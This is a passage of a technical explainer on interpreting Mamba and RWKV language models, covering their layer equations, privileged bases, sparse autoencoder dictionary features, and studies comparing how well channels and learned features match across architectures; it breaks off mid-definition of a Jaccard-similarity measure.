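# Interpreting individual channels and learned dictionary features in Mamba and RWKV

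## What are channels and learned features in Mamba and RWKV?

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Most large language models are transformers, which use an operation called attention to compare each token with all the earlier ones, and so need more memory as the text grows. Mamba and RWKV are recurrent networks. Each layer keeps a memory of fixed size, the recurrent state, which it updates at every token and reads to produce its output. Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba in December 2023. Bo Peng and many collaborators developed RWKV (Receptance Weighted Key Value) and published papers on versions 4 to 7 between 2023 and 2025. At small and medium sizes, both families perform about as well as transformers.

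To explain how a network turns its input into its output, interpretability researchers have to choose a unit of analysis. A layer's activations are a long list of numbers. Researchers can study each number separately, as a channel, or they can study directions, which are fixed weighted combinations of many channels. Work on transformers has tended to study directions. Single channels look more promising in Mamba and RWKV, because their layers process many channels largely separately along the sequence. Which channels are processed separately, and to what degree, depends on the arithmetic of the layers.

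### Inside a Mamba-1 block

A transformer alternates attention layers with small feed-forward networks called MLPs. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) replaced both with a single block repeated throughout the model. The equations below follow the implementation Danielle and Paulo describe in an introductory post on the Alignment Forum, and the sizes are those of Mamba-2.8b, which has 2.8 billion parameters.

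Blocks communicate through the residual stream, the vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds its output to. In Mamba-2.8b it has D = 2,560 entries, the residual coordinates. Write $x_t$ for this vector at token t, after a normalisation step that fixes its overall size. The block begins with two matrices that each widen it to E = 2D = 5,120 entries:

$$a_t = W_a\,x_t, \qquad z_t = W_g\,x_t$$

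Each entry of the widened vector is an inner channel. The vector $a_t$ goes on to the recurrence, while $z_t$ waits to act as a gate. Next comes a short convolution, in which every inner channel e combines its current value with its own three previous values, using four weights that belong to that channel alone. The SiLU function, $\mathrm{SiLU}(u) = u\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(u)$, then leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero:

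$$c_{t,e} = \mathrm{SiLU}\Big(\beta_e + \sum_{j=0}^{3} f_{e,j}\,a_{t-j,e}\Big)$$

The selective recurrence is the heart of the block. From the vector $c_t$ the layer computes a step size for each inner channel and two shared vectors of length N = 16:

$$\Delta_{t,e} = \mathrm{softplus}(w_e\cdot c_t + b_e), \qquad B_t = W_B\,c_t, \qquad C_t = W_C\,c_t$$

Softplus, $\log(1+e^u)$, keeps the step size positive. Each inner channel owns 16 memory slots, and the number n of a slot is its state index. The slots update and produce an output as follows:

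$$h_{t,e,n} = e^{\Delta_{t,e}A_{e,n}}\,h_{t-1,e,n} + \Delta_{t,e}\,B_{t,n}\,c_{t,e}$$

$$y_{t,e} = \sum_{n} C_{t,n}\,h_{t,e,n} + s_e\,c_{t,e}$$

The learned numbers $A_{e,n}$ are always negative, so the old state is multiplied by a decay factor between 0 and 1. A large step size mostly replaces the slot's contents with the current input, while a small one leaves them nearly unchanged. $B_t$ sets how strongly the input enters each slot, $C_t$ sets how strongly each slot contributes to the output, and the last term lets the input bypass the memory. Gu and Dao's paper gives a longer formula for the write term, which the code replaces with a first-order approximation. In the simplest case, with one slot per channel, A = −1 and B = 1, Gu and Dao proved that the update becomes a running average, $h_t = (1-g_t)h_{t-1} + g_t x_t$. The input sets $g_t$, a kind of gate that older recurrent networks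 have used for decades.

Finally the gate multiplies the output channel by channel, and a third matrix narrows the result back to 2,560 entries, which the block adds to the residual stream:

$$o_t = W_o\,\big(y_t \odot \mathrm{SiLU}(z_t)\big)$$

Here ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. One layer's recurrent state holds 5,120 × 16 = 81,920 numbers.

The channels in a Mamba layer are only partly separate. Once the step sizes and the vectors B and C are set, the memory of channel 7 depends only on the inputs to channel 7. But the layer computes the step sizes, B and C from all 5,120 channels, so a strong activation in channel 8 can change how long channel 7 retains information and what it writes to its memory. Silencing one channel therefore also slightly disturbs the memory of all the others in that layer.

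### Time mixing and channel mixing in RWKV

RWKV keeps the transformer's division of labour. Peng, Alcaide and colleagues (2023), in *RWKV*, built each block of RWKV-4 from a time-mixing part, which carries information between tokens, and a channel-mixing part, which resembles an MLP. Both begin with a token shift. Each residual coordinate, after normalisation, blends its value at the current token with its value at the previous one, in a proportion μ that the model learns for that coordinate. A matrix follows:

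$$k_t = W_k\big(\mu_k\odot x_t + (1-\mu_k)\odot x_{t-1}\big)$$

The value $v_t$ and the receptance $r_t$ have the same form with their own weights. Every time-mixing channel then keeps two running sums, one weighted by the values and one that serves to normalise:

$$p_t = e^{-w}\odot p_{t-1} + e^{k_t}\odot v_t, \qquad q_t = e^{-w}\odot q_{t-1} + e^{k_t}$$

The ratio of the two is a weighted average of past values, in which a token counts for more if its key was large and for less the older it is. The current token gets a separate learned bonus u:

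$$o_t = W_o\left(\sigma(r_t)\odot\frac{p_{t-1} + e^{u+k_t}\odot v_t}{q_{t-1} + e^{u+k_t}}\right)$$

where σ is the sigmoid function. Nothing in the update crosses from one channel to another, and the decay w depends on the channel but not on the text. There are as many time-mixing channels as residual coordinates, though they are different things: a full matrix stands between the two, and time-mixing channel 7 has no particular tie to residual coordinate 7.

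Channel mixing has no such memory. It looks back one token through the token shift and then computes

$$o'_t = \sigma(r'_t)\odot W_{v'}\max(k'_t, 0)^2$$

The vector $k'_t$ is wider than the residual stream (four times as wide in RWKV-4), and its entries are ordinary hidden neurons that fire when their inputs are positive. Mamba-1 has no close equivalent. Methods that depend on MLP neurons therefore have an obvious target in RWKV but not in Mamba.

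The memory changed shape with the next version. Peng, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *Eagle and Finch*, presented RWKV-5 and RWKV-6, which split the channels into heads and give each head a square matrix for a state. Entry (i, j) of the matrix pairs coordinate i of the key with coordinate j of the value:

$$S_{t,ij} = w_i\,S_{t-1,ij} + k_{t,i}\,v_{t,j}$$

In RWKV-5 the decay $w_i$ is a constant between 0 and 1, but in RWKV-6 the layer computes it from the input at each token, as Mamba does. In both versions, each entry of the matrix evolves independently of the others.

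RWKV-7 gives that up. In the version that Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, describe, the layer also looks up what the state currently holds under a removal key $\hat\kappa_t$ and subtracts a share of it:

$$S_{t,ij} = w_{t,i}\,S_{t-1,ij} - \alpha_{t,i}\,\hat\kappa_{t,i}\sum_l \hat\kappa_{t,l}\,S_{t-1,lj} + \tilde k_{t,i}\,v_{t,j}$$

The sum over l runs across all the key coordinates of the head, so the coordinates no longer evolve separately. Each head's matrix is 64 by 64. With a residual stream of 2,560 entries, each layer has 40 heads and 163,840 state numbers, while RWKV-4 would hold 5,120 at the same width. Channel mixing no longer has a gate and is now a plain two-layer MLP.

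### Which coordinates does the arithmetic single out?

If we rotate a vector inside a network, and rotate the matrices that write and read it to match, the network may still compute exactly the same function. In that case, the vector's coordinates are arbitrary, no more special than random directions. If the function changes, some operation treats the coordinates individually, and they form a "privileged basis". *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gives the transformer's residual stream as an example without a privileged basis and the neurons of its MLPs as an example with one.

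Applying the test to the equations above gives a different result for each kind of unit. In the table, "relabelling" means reordering the units without mixing them.

| Unit | Operations that single it out | Changes of basis that leave the function intact |
|---|---|---|
| Residual coordinate in Mamba | none | any rotation |
| Residual coordinate in RWKV | token shift; in versions 4 to 6 also the channel-mixing gate | relabelling |
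| Inner channel in Mamba-1 | own convolution filter, SiLU, own decay rates, gate | relabelling |
| State index in Mamba-1 | unequal decay rates | relabelling and rescaling |
| Head in Mamba-2 | own decay at each token | relabelling of whole heads |
| Inner channel within a Mamba-2 head | convolution filter, SiLU and gate, but not the recurrence | relabelling |
| State index in Mamba-2 | convolution and SiLU on B and C, but not the recurrence | relabelling |
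| Hidden neuron in RWKV channel mixing | squared ReLU | relabelling and positive rescaling |

The case for studying individual inner channels is strongest in Mamba-1, where four separate operations act on them one at a time. The case for studying individual state indices is weaker. The layer computes B and C by plain matrix multiplication, so their weights could absorb a rotation of the state indices if the decay rates were all equal. Gu and Dao initialize these rates to −1, −2, −3 and so on, so the 16 slots of a channel decay at 16 different speeds at the start of training. Even so, doubling a slot's write weight and halving its read weight leaves every output unchanged, so the magnitude of a state value is not very informative on its own.

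Mamba-2 needs more care. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, grouped the inner channels into heads of typically 64 or 128 and gave each head a single decay number per token, $a_t$, in place of Mamba-1's separate rate for every slot. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes the resulting layer as a local memory, which the convolution supplies, followed by a linear state update with one input-dependent decay between 0 and 1. Write $c_t$ for the inner channels of one head after the convolution. The head's state is a matrix with one row per state index and one column per channel:

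$$H_t = a_t H_{t-1} + B_t\,c_t^\top, \qquad y_t = H_t^\top C_t$$

Now replace B by QB and C by QC, where Q is any rotation. The state becomes QH, because a single number $a_t$ multiplies every row alike, and the output becomes $(QH_t)^\top QC_t = H_t^\top C_t$, exactly what it was. The recurrence by itself cannot tell one state index from another. (By the same reasoning it cannot tell apart the channels within a head.)

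Other parts of the layer break this rotational symmetry. Dao and Gu pass B and C through SiLU by default, and the released code also runs the short convolution over them, with a separate filter for each entry. Applying SiLU after a rotation gives a different result from applying it before, so the symmetry fails. The reason is rather incidental, since dropping this activation lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 11.66 to 11.58 in their own small-scale comparison, and they suggested that removing it might be the simpler design. *Mamba-3* (2026) removes both the short convolution and its activation. It also makes the state complex-valued using rotary embeddings, which rotate coordinates in pairs, so the natural unit along that axis would be a pair of state indices rather than a single one.

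Judging by the equations alone, the residual stream has a privileged basis in RWKV but not in Mamba. Every Mamba block reads from and writes to the residual stream through matrices, and the normalisation step depends only on the vector's length, apart from learned scale factors that can be folded into the next matrix. Rotating the residual stream and adjusting the matrices to match therefore leaves the model's output unchanged. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) states the general result as a proposition that, in an idealised class of residual networks, an exact change of basis preserves the network while mixing all its residual coordinates. RWKV falls outside that class because its token shift blends each residual coordinate with the previous token's value in a proportion specific to that coordinate. Up to version 6, its channel-mixing gate also multiplies the output coordinate by coordinate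 just before the block adds it to the stream.

The equations do not determine what training produces, however. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the rotation test on 12 trained models, including three Mamba models of 130 to 790 million parameters. They fed 627 sentences to pairs of models, matched each residual coordinate of one model to the most correlated coordinate of the other, and checked the matches on held-out sentences. When they randomly rotated one model's coordinates and repeated the matching, the average correlation fell only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25, but it fell in all 12 pairs. Coordinates from a rotation optimised for the matching matched much better than the original ones. The paper therefore calls the axes "partially canonical", meaning that they are not arbitrary but are far from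 the best available.

The effect seems to come mostly from training. De Varda and colleagues compared models from Pythia, a family of transformers with public training checkpoints, that differed only in random seed and data order. The gap between original and rotated coordinates was about 0.003 before training and 0.014 at the end. They name the optimiser Adam as one possible cause, since it scales the update of each weight separately, which makes its updates depend on the choice of coordinates even where the architecture does not. The Mamba models behaved much like the transformers. The study included no RWKV model, so it remains open whether the special role RWKV's architecture gives its residual coordinates makes them more meaningful after training.

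### Directions, superposition and dictionaries

A privileged basis lets a network give each coordinate its own meaning but doesn't guarantee it, and many single units respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A direction is a unit vector d, and the strength of a feature along it is the dot product d · x. In word embeddings, for example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives a direction for gender.

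Superposition works because most features are absent most of the time. Suppose a network represents three features in a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. When only the first is active, with strength 1, it reads as 1 along its own direction and as −0.5 along the other two, and a function that sets negative values to zero removes the error. When two are active together, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1, but this error occurs only as often as features coincide. At least one of the plane's two coordinates responds to several features.

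One of two common ways to look for directions is to train a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier, on activations with known labels. For example, a probe can be trained to tell sentences with a plural subject from sentences with a singular one. Its weight vector is a direction. A probe can only find what the researcher thought to label, and its success proves that the information is present but not that the network uses it.

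A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It is a small network that rebuilds an activation vector x from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. An encoder decides how active each entry is, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\cdot x + b_i\big), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty, with weight λ, on the total activity:

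$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{i} f_i(x)$$

The penalty drives most of the $f_i$ to zero on any given token. In practice, one also has to limit the length of the directions $d_i$, since otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its directions to compensate. A dictionary feature is one entry of this dictionary, with its direction $d_i$ and activation $f_i$ on each token. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained such SAEs on the residual streams of Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M. Both streams have 768 coordinates, and each dictionary had 24,576 entries, or 32 per coordinate.

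If all the activations are rotated and the SAE's encoder and decoder are rotated to match, the loss stays exactly the same, so the method has no built-in preference for the network's own axes, the channels. Where a single channel does carry a single feature, the dictionary can still contain an entry that points along that channel, and the two units of analysis then agree.

### How unequal decay turns a direction

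The direction of a recurrent state can change without new input because its channels can decay at different rates, a difficulty that doesn't arise in the residual stream at a single token. For example, suppose the state has two channels with one memory slot each, and the first keeps 0.9 of its content at every step while the second keeps 0.5. If both receive a single input of 1, the state starts at (1, 1), which is 45 degrees from each axis. After five steps with no further input, the first channel holds 0.9⁵ = 0.590 and the second holds 0.5⁵ = 0.031. The state is now smaller and lies about 3 degrees from the first channel's axis, so it has rotated by about 42 degrees.

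A probe trained to detect the item just after its arrival, along the 45-degree line, would point in the wrong direction five tokens later. An SAE trained on the state might need several entries for the same item, depending on how long ago it arrived. The channel axes are the only directions that unequal decay does not change, so a memory that lies wholly in the first channel shrinks but keeps its direction.

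Mamba-1 complicates the example because its decay factors are $e^{\Delta A}$, and the step size Δ depends on the text. Doubling Δ turns the factors 0.9 and 0.5 into 0.81 and 0.25, which is as much decay as two tokens would cause at the original Δ. How far a direction has turned therefore depends on the sum of the step sizes since the item entered the state, and the number of tokens is only a rough guide to that sum. In a Mamba-2 head, all entries share one decay, so a memory written at 45 degrees stays at 45 degrees while it fades, and it still makes sense to look for a fixed direction. Because the state is still a matrix, some researchers have given their dictionaries matrix-shaped entries.

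### The same words for different things

The original papers use the word "feature" in different senses. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) use it for a Mamba layer's inner channels, which they sort by how fast they decay. In work on SAEs, a feature is a dictionary entry. A statement that a Mamba feature carries a fact can therefore refer to one coordinate or to a direction across hundreds of them.

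"Neuron" is also ambiguous. *Toy Models of Superposition* reserves the word for coordinates in a privileged basis. De Varda and colleagues use "neuron" and "unit" for residual coordinates, which would not count as neurons under that stricter definition. Wang and colleagues treat the activations after a SiLU as Mamba's closest equivalent to MLP neurons. Some writers also call the entries of an SAE neurons, which is accurate for the autoencoder because they are its hidden units, but misleading as a description of the language model.

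"Channel" may mean a residual coordinate, as in RWKV's "channel mixing", or an inner channel, as in most writing on Mamba. Some pruning papers use "SSM channel" for a state index in a state space model (SSM), the family of models that includes Mamba. Dao and Gu count every entry of a head's state matrix as an independent channel when they describe their algorithm.

Papers also use different letters for the same quantities. Gu and Dao use h for the recurrent state. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) uses h for the residual stream and s for the output of the recurrence, and Endy and colleagues use x for the recurrent state. Checking a vector's dimension is usually a quicker way to identify it. In Mamba-2.8b, a vector of 2,560 numbers belongs to the residual stream, one of 5,120 consists of inner channels, and one of 16 has an entry for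 each state index.

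## Do channels or dictionary features match better across architectures?

Two language models trained on the same text have to solve the same prediction problem. If a unit in one model detects something both models need, such as the phrase "more or less", the other model should have a matching unit. Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of this idea for Mamba, matching first single units and then dictionary features between Mamba and a transformer. The mean correlation was 0.29 for single units and 0.68 for dictionary features. But the two comparisons differed in more than the type of unit, so the result is weaker evidence against channels than it looks.

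### The matching experiment

The transformer was Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers, while Mamba-130M has 24. Both models were trained on the Pile and use the same tokenizer. The shared tokenizer is essential because the method lines up activations token by token. Each block is followed by one of the 24,576-entry SAEs described earlier, so Pythia has 294,912 dictionary features in all and Mamba has 589,824.

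Wang and colleagues ran 1 million tokens from SlimPajama, a large text collection, through both models and recorded the activation of every feature on every token. For each Pythia feature i they then searched all layers of Mamba for the feature j whose activations followed it most closely:

$$\rho_i^{p\to m} = \max_j \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(v_i^p-\mu_i^p)(v_j^m-\mu_j^m)\big]}{\sigma_i^p\,\sigma_j^m}$$

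Here $v_i^p$ is the list of a million activations of the Pythia feature, $v_j^m$ is the list for the Mamba feature, and μ and σ are their means and standard deviations. The result is the maximum pairwise Pearson correlation, or MPPC. A value of 1 means the two features rise and fall together in exact proportion. Several Pythia features may share the same best match in Mamba.

For the single units, they applied the formula to Pythia's MLP neurons and Mamba's activations after a SiLU. Pythia has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 such neurons, and Mamba happens to have the same number of inner channels, 24 × 1,536. (Mamba applies SiLU in two places, to the output of the convolution and to the gate. The paper does not specify which of the two it used, and using both would double the count.)

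The neurons had a mean MPPC of 0.291, with fewer than 15% above 0.4. The dictionary features had a mean of 0.681, with over 55% above 0.7 and more than a quarter above 0.95. Taking the maximum over many candidates always inflates the score somewhat, so Wang and colleagues also matched the Pythia features against a random dictionary with as many entries as Mamba's and the same sparsity. They repeated this 16 times and estimated that the random dictionary's mean would exceed 0.196 less than 1% of the time. The random baseline for neurons was 0.078.

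These figures come from the version presented at ICLR 2025. In the October 2024 preprint, Wang and colleagues used a different text collection, OpenWebText, and reported 0.74 for dictionary features and 0.30 for neurons, without a random baseline. They wrote that the neuron comparison "almost exhibits zero sign of similarity". That claim is too strong given the baseline they added later. The neuron score of 0.291 is nearly four times the random baseline of 0.078, so individual neurons match weakly across the two architectures, but better than chance.

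### Why compare Pythia with itself?

A mean of 0.681 is hard to interpret on its own, because the shortfall from 1 reflects randomness in training as well as the change of architecture from Pythia to Mamba. SAE training starts from random weights, so a second run on the same model finds a somewhat different dictionary. Training the language model is also partly random.

Wang and colleagues therefore measured the two sources separately. When they trained a second set of SAEs on the same Pythia model, the mean MPPC between the two sets was 0.806. When they trained SAEs on another Pythia model, with a different random seed and data order, it was 0.725. Reading the means as steps down from 1, retraining the dictionaries costs 0.194, retraining the language model costs another 0.081, and replacing the transformer with Mamba costs only 0.044 more. (The preprint's figures on OpenWebText were 0.81,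 0.76 and 0.74.)

The last step stays small when conditions change. Each number in the table is the mean MPPC between Pythia's features and their best matches. Top-k SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest activations on each token and set the rest to zero.

| Condition | Mamba | Another Pythia model | New SAEs on the same Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| Half the sparsity penalty | 0.673 | 0.717 | 0.800 |
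| Double the sparsity penalty | 0.720 | 0.766 | 0.833 |
| Dictionaries twice as large | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 |
| Top-k SAEs | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 |
| Computer code instead of general text | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 |

The gap between the first two columns is between 0.03 and 0.06 throughout. More than 60% of Pythia's individual features match Mamba and the other Pythia model equally well, to within 0.05. For 90% of all its features, the difference lies between −0.23 and 0.07.

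I would not read 0.044 as the price of changing the architecture, though.

The search in Mamba has twice as many candidates as the search in a second Pythia model, which should raise its score a little. The score also depends on the direction of the search. Starting from Mamba's features and looking for matches in Pythia gives a mean of 0.74, higher than between the two Pythia models in either direction (0.72 and 0.71). Wang and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's larger share of simple features, which are easy to match. The mean therefore depends on which features a model has as well as on how many of them the other model shares.

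### Which features find a partner?

A feature in layer l of Pythia usually has its best match near layer 2l of Mamba, which is the same relative depth. The formula doesn't use depth, so accidental matches wouldn't be expected to line up this way. The pattern is less regular when Mamba features are matched to Pythia, as the first five layers of Mamba mostly match the first two of Pythia. It also breaks down in Pythia's last layer, possibly because the SAE there is poor. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) had already reported the same tendency for neurons in transformers that differ only in their random seed.

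Most features with a correlation close to 1 are very simple and respond to a single token, a word ending or a punctuation mark. A layer-6 feature in Pythia and a layer-12 feature in Mamba both respond to the phrase "more or less", with a correlation of 0.830. Features that respond to broader themes have lower correlations. For example, a Pythia feature that responds to kinds of intellectual works has a correlation of only 0.355 with its best match in Mamba, which responds to words connected with books, videos and events. Features that share a theme can respond most strongly to different examples of it, which lowers their Pearson correlation. Most features with a correlation below about 0.2 show no recognisable pattern.

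To check this on a larger scale, Wang and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o rate each feature's complexity from ten excerpts on which the feature was most active. Simpler features did have higher correlations, both with Mamba and with the other Pythia model. But the ratings are rough: GPT-4o's scores explained only 29% of the variation in human experts' ratings of complexity for 64 features, and 17% of the variation in their ratings of how consistent the pattern was for 32 features.

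The strongest matches are the least informative about architecture, because any two models given the same tokens are likely to represent the current token. Complex features tend to match less well, so a low correlation may mean that Mamba lacks the feature or only that the feature is complex. Comparing each feature's score with its score in the second Pythia model removes some of this ambiguity, but Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature specific to one architecture.

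A high correlation between activations also doesn't show that two features play the same role. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired features of different transformers by the same kind of maximum correlation, then tested whether features close together in one dictionary were also close together in the other. The similarity between the dictionaries' geometries rose considerably once they removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces, line breaks and padding, and slightly further when they removed cases in which several features shared one partner. Both kinds of pair count fully towards a mean MPPC. Nagaraj (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, also reports close agreement between Mamba and Pythia features, using a different measure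 of overlap.

### Weaker matches with RWKV

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with RWKV-4 at 169 million parameters. The results were lower and depended heavily on the direction of the search:

| Features from | Best match in | Mean MPPC |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Mamba | 0.68 |
| Mamba | Pythia | 0.74 |
| Pythia | RWKV | 0.61 |
| RWKV | Pythia | 0.49 |
| Mamba | RWKV | 0.71 |
| RWKV | Mamba | 0.55 |

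In the preprint, Wang and colleagues suggested that SAE training or some unknown factor might explain the lower numbers, and declined to conclude that Mamba resembles a transformer more than RWKV does. The asymmetry gives some support to the SAE training explanation. Mamba's features match features in RWKV almost as well as in Pythia (0.71 against 0.74), so the RWKV dictionaries do contain many of the common features. RWKV's own features match less well in the other two models, as one would expect if its dictionaries also held many poorly trained entries. But the same numbers would appear if RWKV had many features that the other two models lack. Training a second set of SAEs on the same RWKV model would help decide between these explanations, because genuine RWKV features should mostly reappear and poorly trained entries should not.

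### What else differs between the two comparisons?

The neuron comparison uses single coordinates and the SAE comparison uses learned directions, and the contrast between 0.29 and 0.68 is tempting to read as a verdict on that choice. But the neurons sit inside the layers, while the SAEs read the residual stream between them. Only two of the four combinations of location and unit appear in the experiment:

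| Location | Single coordinates | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the layers | 0.291 | not measured |
| Residual stream | not measured | 0.681 |

Where the activations are taken from could matter a good deal. The residual stream starts with the identity of the current token and accumulates the output of every earlier layer, so the same feature can appear in the dictionaries of many layers and be matched in any of them. An activation inside a layer is an intermediate step in one particular computation. Mamba's inner channels also feed a recurrence or gate its output, which Pythia's MLP neurons don't do.

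Differences in timing may add to the mismatch. In a separate experiment on repeated sequences, Wang and colleagues found that Mamba often writes information about a token into its recurrent state one position late, through the convolution. If an inner channel responds to a word one token after the corresponding Pythia neuron does, their correlation could be close to zero even though they detect the same thing. The convolution reaches back at most three tokens, so repeating the search with the activations shifted by one, two and three tokens would show how often this happens.

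The number of candidates also differs. Each Pythia neuron has 36,864 possible partners if the comparison used one set of SiLU activations, and each Pythia dictionary feature has 589,824, or 16 times as many. Sparsity can inflate the maximum correlation further. If two features each fire on five of the million tokens, with the same strength each time, and share one of those tokens by chance, their correlation is about 0.2. Such coincidences are common in a large enough pool.

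The available figures suggest that pool size explains only a small part of the 0.39 gap. Doubling all the dictionaries raised the mean from 0.681 to 0.701. Going from 36,864 to 589,824 candidates takes four doublings, which would account for about 0.08 of the gap if each added 0.02. This extrapolation is crude because the doubling changed Pythia's dictionaries too. Subtracting the random baselines leaves 0.21 for neurons and at least 0.48 for dictionary features, so the features' advantage shrinks but remains large.

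The neuron comparison also lacks the seed comparisons that make the SAE result interpretable. Without matching Pythia's neurons to those of another Pythia model, it is impossible to tell how much of their low score comes from Mamba. Gurnee and colleagues did something close to this. They computed the best correlation of each neuron with neurons in models trained from other seeds, using 100 million tokens, and subtracted the best correlation it achieved after a random rotation of the other model's layers:

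$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\Big(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\Big)$$

M is the set of other models, and the bar marks correlations with the rotated activations. A neuron counted as universal if this excess was above 0.5. Only 1.26% of neurons qualified in Pythia-160M, the transformer that Wang and colleagues used, and between 1% and 5% qualified in two sizes of GPT-2. Most neurons therefore have no close counterpart even in a model with the same architecture, so much of the poor match with Mamba probably has little to do with the difference in architecture.

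### Controls that would separate the explanations

Matching residual coordinates between Pythia and Mamba would fill the lower-left cell of the table and hold the location fixed. The average of 0.27 that de Varda and colleagues found for matched residual coordinates is a rough guide to the likely result. It is close to the neuron result here, though it comes from different texts and model pairs. If the Pythia and Mamba coordinates also scored near 0.3, location alone could not explain why SAE features match so much better.

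Even then, the two residual streams could contain the same information despite a poor match between their coordinates. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained an SAE on one Pythia-70M model and applied it to the activations of others that differed only in their seed. The reconstructions were worse than predicting the average activation. A single rotation, fitted on one batch of activations, brought them within 0.025 of the explained variance that the SAE achieved on its own model. The fitted rotations looked random, so residual coordinates would match poorly between these models, even though the SAE can recover nearly all the same information after rotation.

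Randomly rotating the inner activations would test whether the channel axes have special status in the comparison. Wang and colleagues do not explain how they built their random baseline for neurons, so their 0.078 cannot substitute for a rotation baseline. If Mamba's inner channels matched Pythia's neurons at 0.29 and rotated channels matched at 0.28, the axes would have no special status. If the rotated score fell to 0.10, the axes would carry some shared meaning, even if the matches were modest. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reuses the rotation baseline to follow neurons through training, so the method is readily available.

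SAEs trained on the inner activations would fill the upper-right cell. If their features matched well across the two models, the learned directions would explain most of the 0.68, but if they matched no better than single neurons, the advantage would come mainly from the residual stream. A fair comparison would also search the same number of candidates in both cases, for example by repeatedly drawing 36,864 dictionary entries at random. Matching neurons between two Pythia models and between two Mamba models would separate the effect of architecture from that of the seed.

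Single units in RWKV are more natural to compare with a transformer's than those in Mamba, because RWKV's channel-mixing neurons have mostly the same role as a transformer's MLP neurons. Their activation functions differ, but that is a smaller obstacle than in Mamba, where an MLP neuron is compared with the input to a recurrence.

### Why an unmatched channel may still be interpretable

A correlation between two models measures whether they divide their information among neurons or channels in the same way. Suppose that both models contain the same features, all independent and equally variable, but every neuron adds up three of them. If a neuron in one model shares a single feature with its best match in the other, their correlation is 1/3, close to the observed 0.291, even though the models' features are identical. If a Mamba channel represents just one of those features, its correlation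 with a Pythia neuron that mixes three is at most 1/√3, or 0.58, so a channel with a perfectly clear meaning would look like a mediocre match.

SAE features provide direct evidence that a unit can be interpretable without having a match. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M, changing only the random seed. They paired the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two seeds shared only 42% of their features, and the share fell to 30% for a larger dictionary on Llama 3 8B. Yet one unshared feature, whose assigned partner had a similarity of only 0.10, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. It scored 0.865 out of 1 on an automated test of whether an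 explanation predicts where a feature fires. Shared features scored higher on average, so a match is useful evidence of a clear meaning, but many unshared features also scored well.

(The 42% does not contradict the 0.806 that Wang and colleagues found between SAE seeds. They averaged a correlation of activations and allowed features to share a partner, while Paulo and Belrose applied a strict threshold to the directions. The latter also used Top-k SAEs in their main experiment, which they found to be less reproducible, in line with the lower figure of 0.726 for Top-k SAEs in the Mamba study.)

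*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for part of this. SAE features that fail to reappear under another seed often belong to a small group of directions that reappears as a whole, but each training run divides the group differently. Similarly, several of Mamba's inner channels might jointly carry what several Pythia neurons carry, even if no single channel closely matches a single neuron. Detecting this would require matching small groups of units instead of individual ones.

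There is some evidence that unmatched neurons in transformers are hard to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons are usually weakly active and occasionally very active, as expected of a unit with a single meaning, and most of those they examined had a clear interpretation. The activations of the other neurons usually followed a roughly normal distribution, as a sum of many unrelated features would. The same statistics are easy to compute for Mamba's inner channels and would be a better guide to whether a channel has a single meaning than its correlation with a transformer neuron.

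Some Mamba channels may do things that have no counterpart in a transformer. An inner channel with slow decay can hold information over hundreds of tokens, which a transformer doesn't need to do because it can access the original token through attention. A search for units shared with Pythia would miss such a channel even if its role in Mamba were simple and important. Finding it requires intervening in Mamba itself, for example by silencing the channel and measuring what the model can no longer recall.

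## Could the apparent advantage of dictionary features come from how it is measured?

In September 2026, Nagaraj and colleagues reported that 99.98% of the dictionary features in a Mamba model were "aligned" with a feature in Pythia, but they measured overlap without a chance baseline. The figure therefore does not establish that almost no features are specific to one architecture, or that the match is stronger than the mean correlation of 0.68 that Wang and colleagues found. In studies of transformers that included suitable baselines, the advantage of dictionary features over single neurons was smaller than earlier work suggested.

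### What does 99.98% aligned mean?

Nagaraj and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of English Wikipedia through Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M and read the residual stream halfway up each model. For Pythia they used a public SAE with 32,768 features, and for Mamba they trained their own with 12,288. They ignored how strongly a feature fired and recorded only the set T of tokens on which its activation was above zero. The Jaccard similarity of a Mamba feature m and a Pythia feature q is the number of tokens on which both fire, divided by the number on which at least one does:

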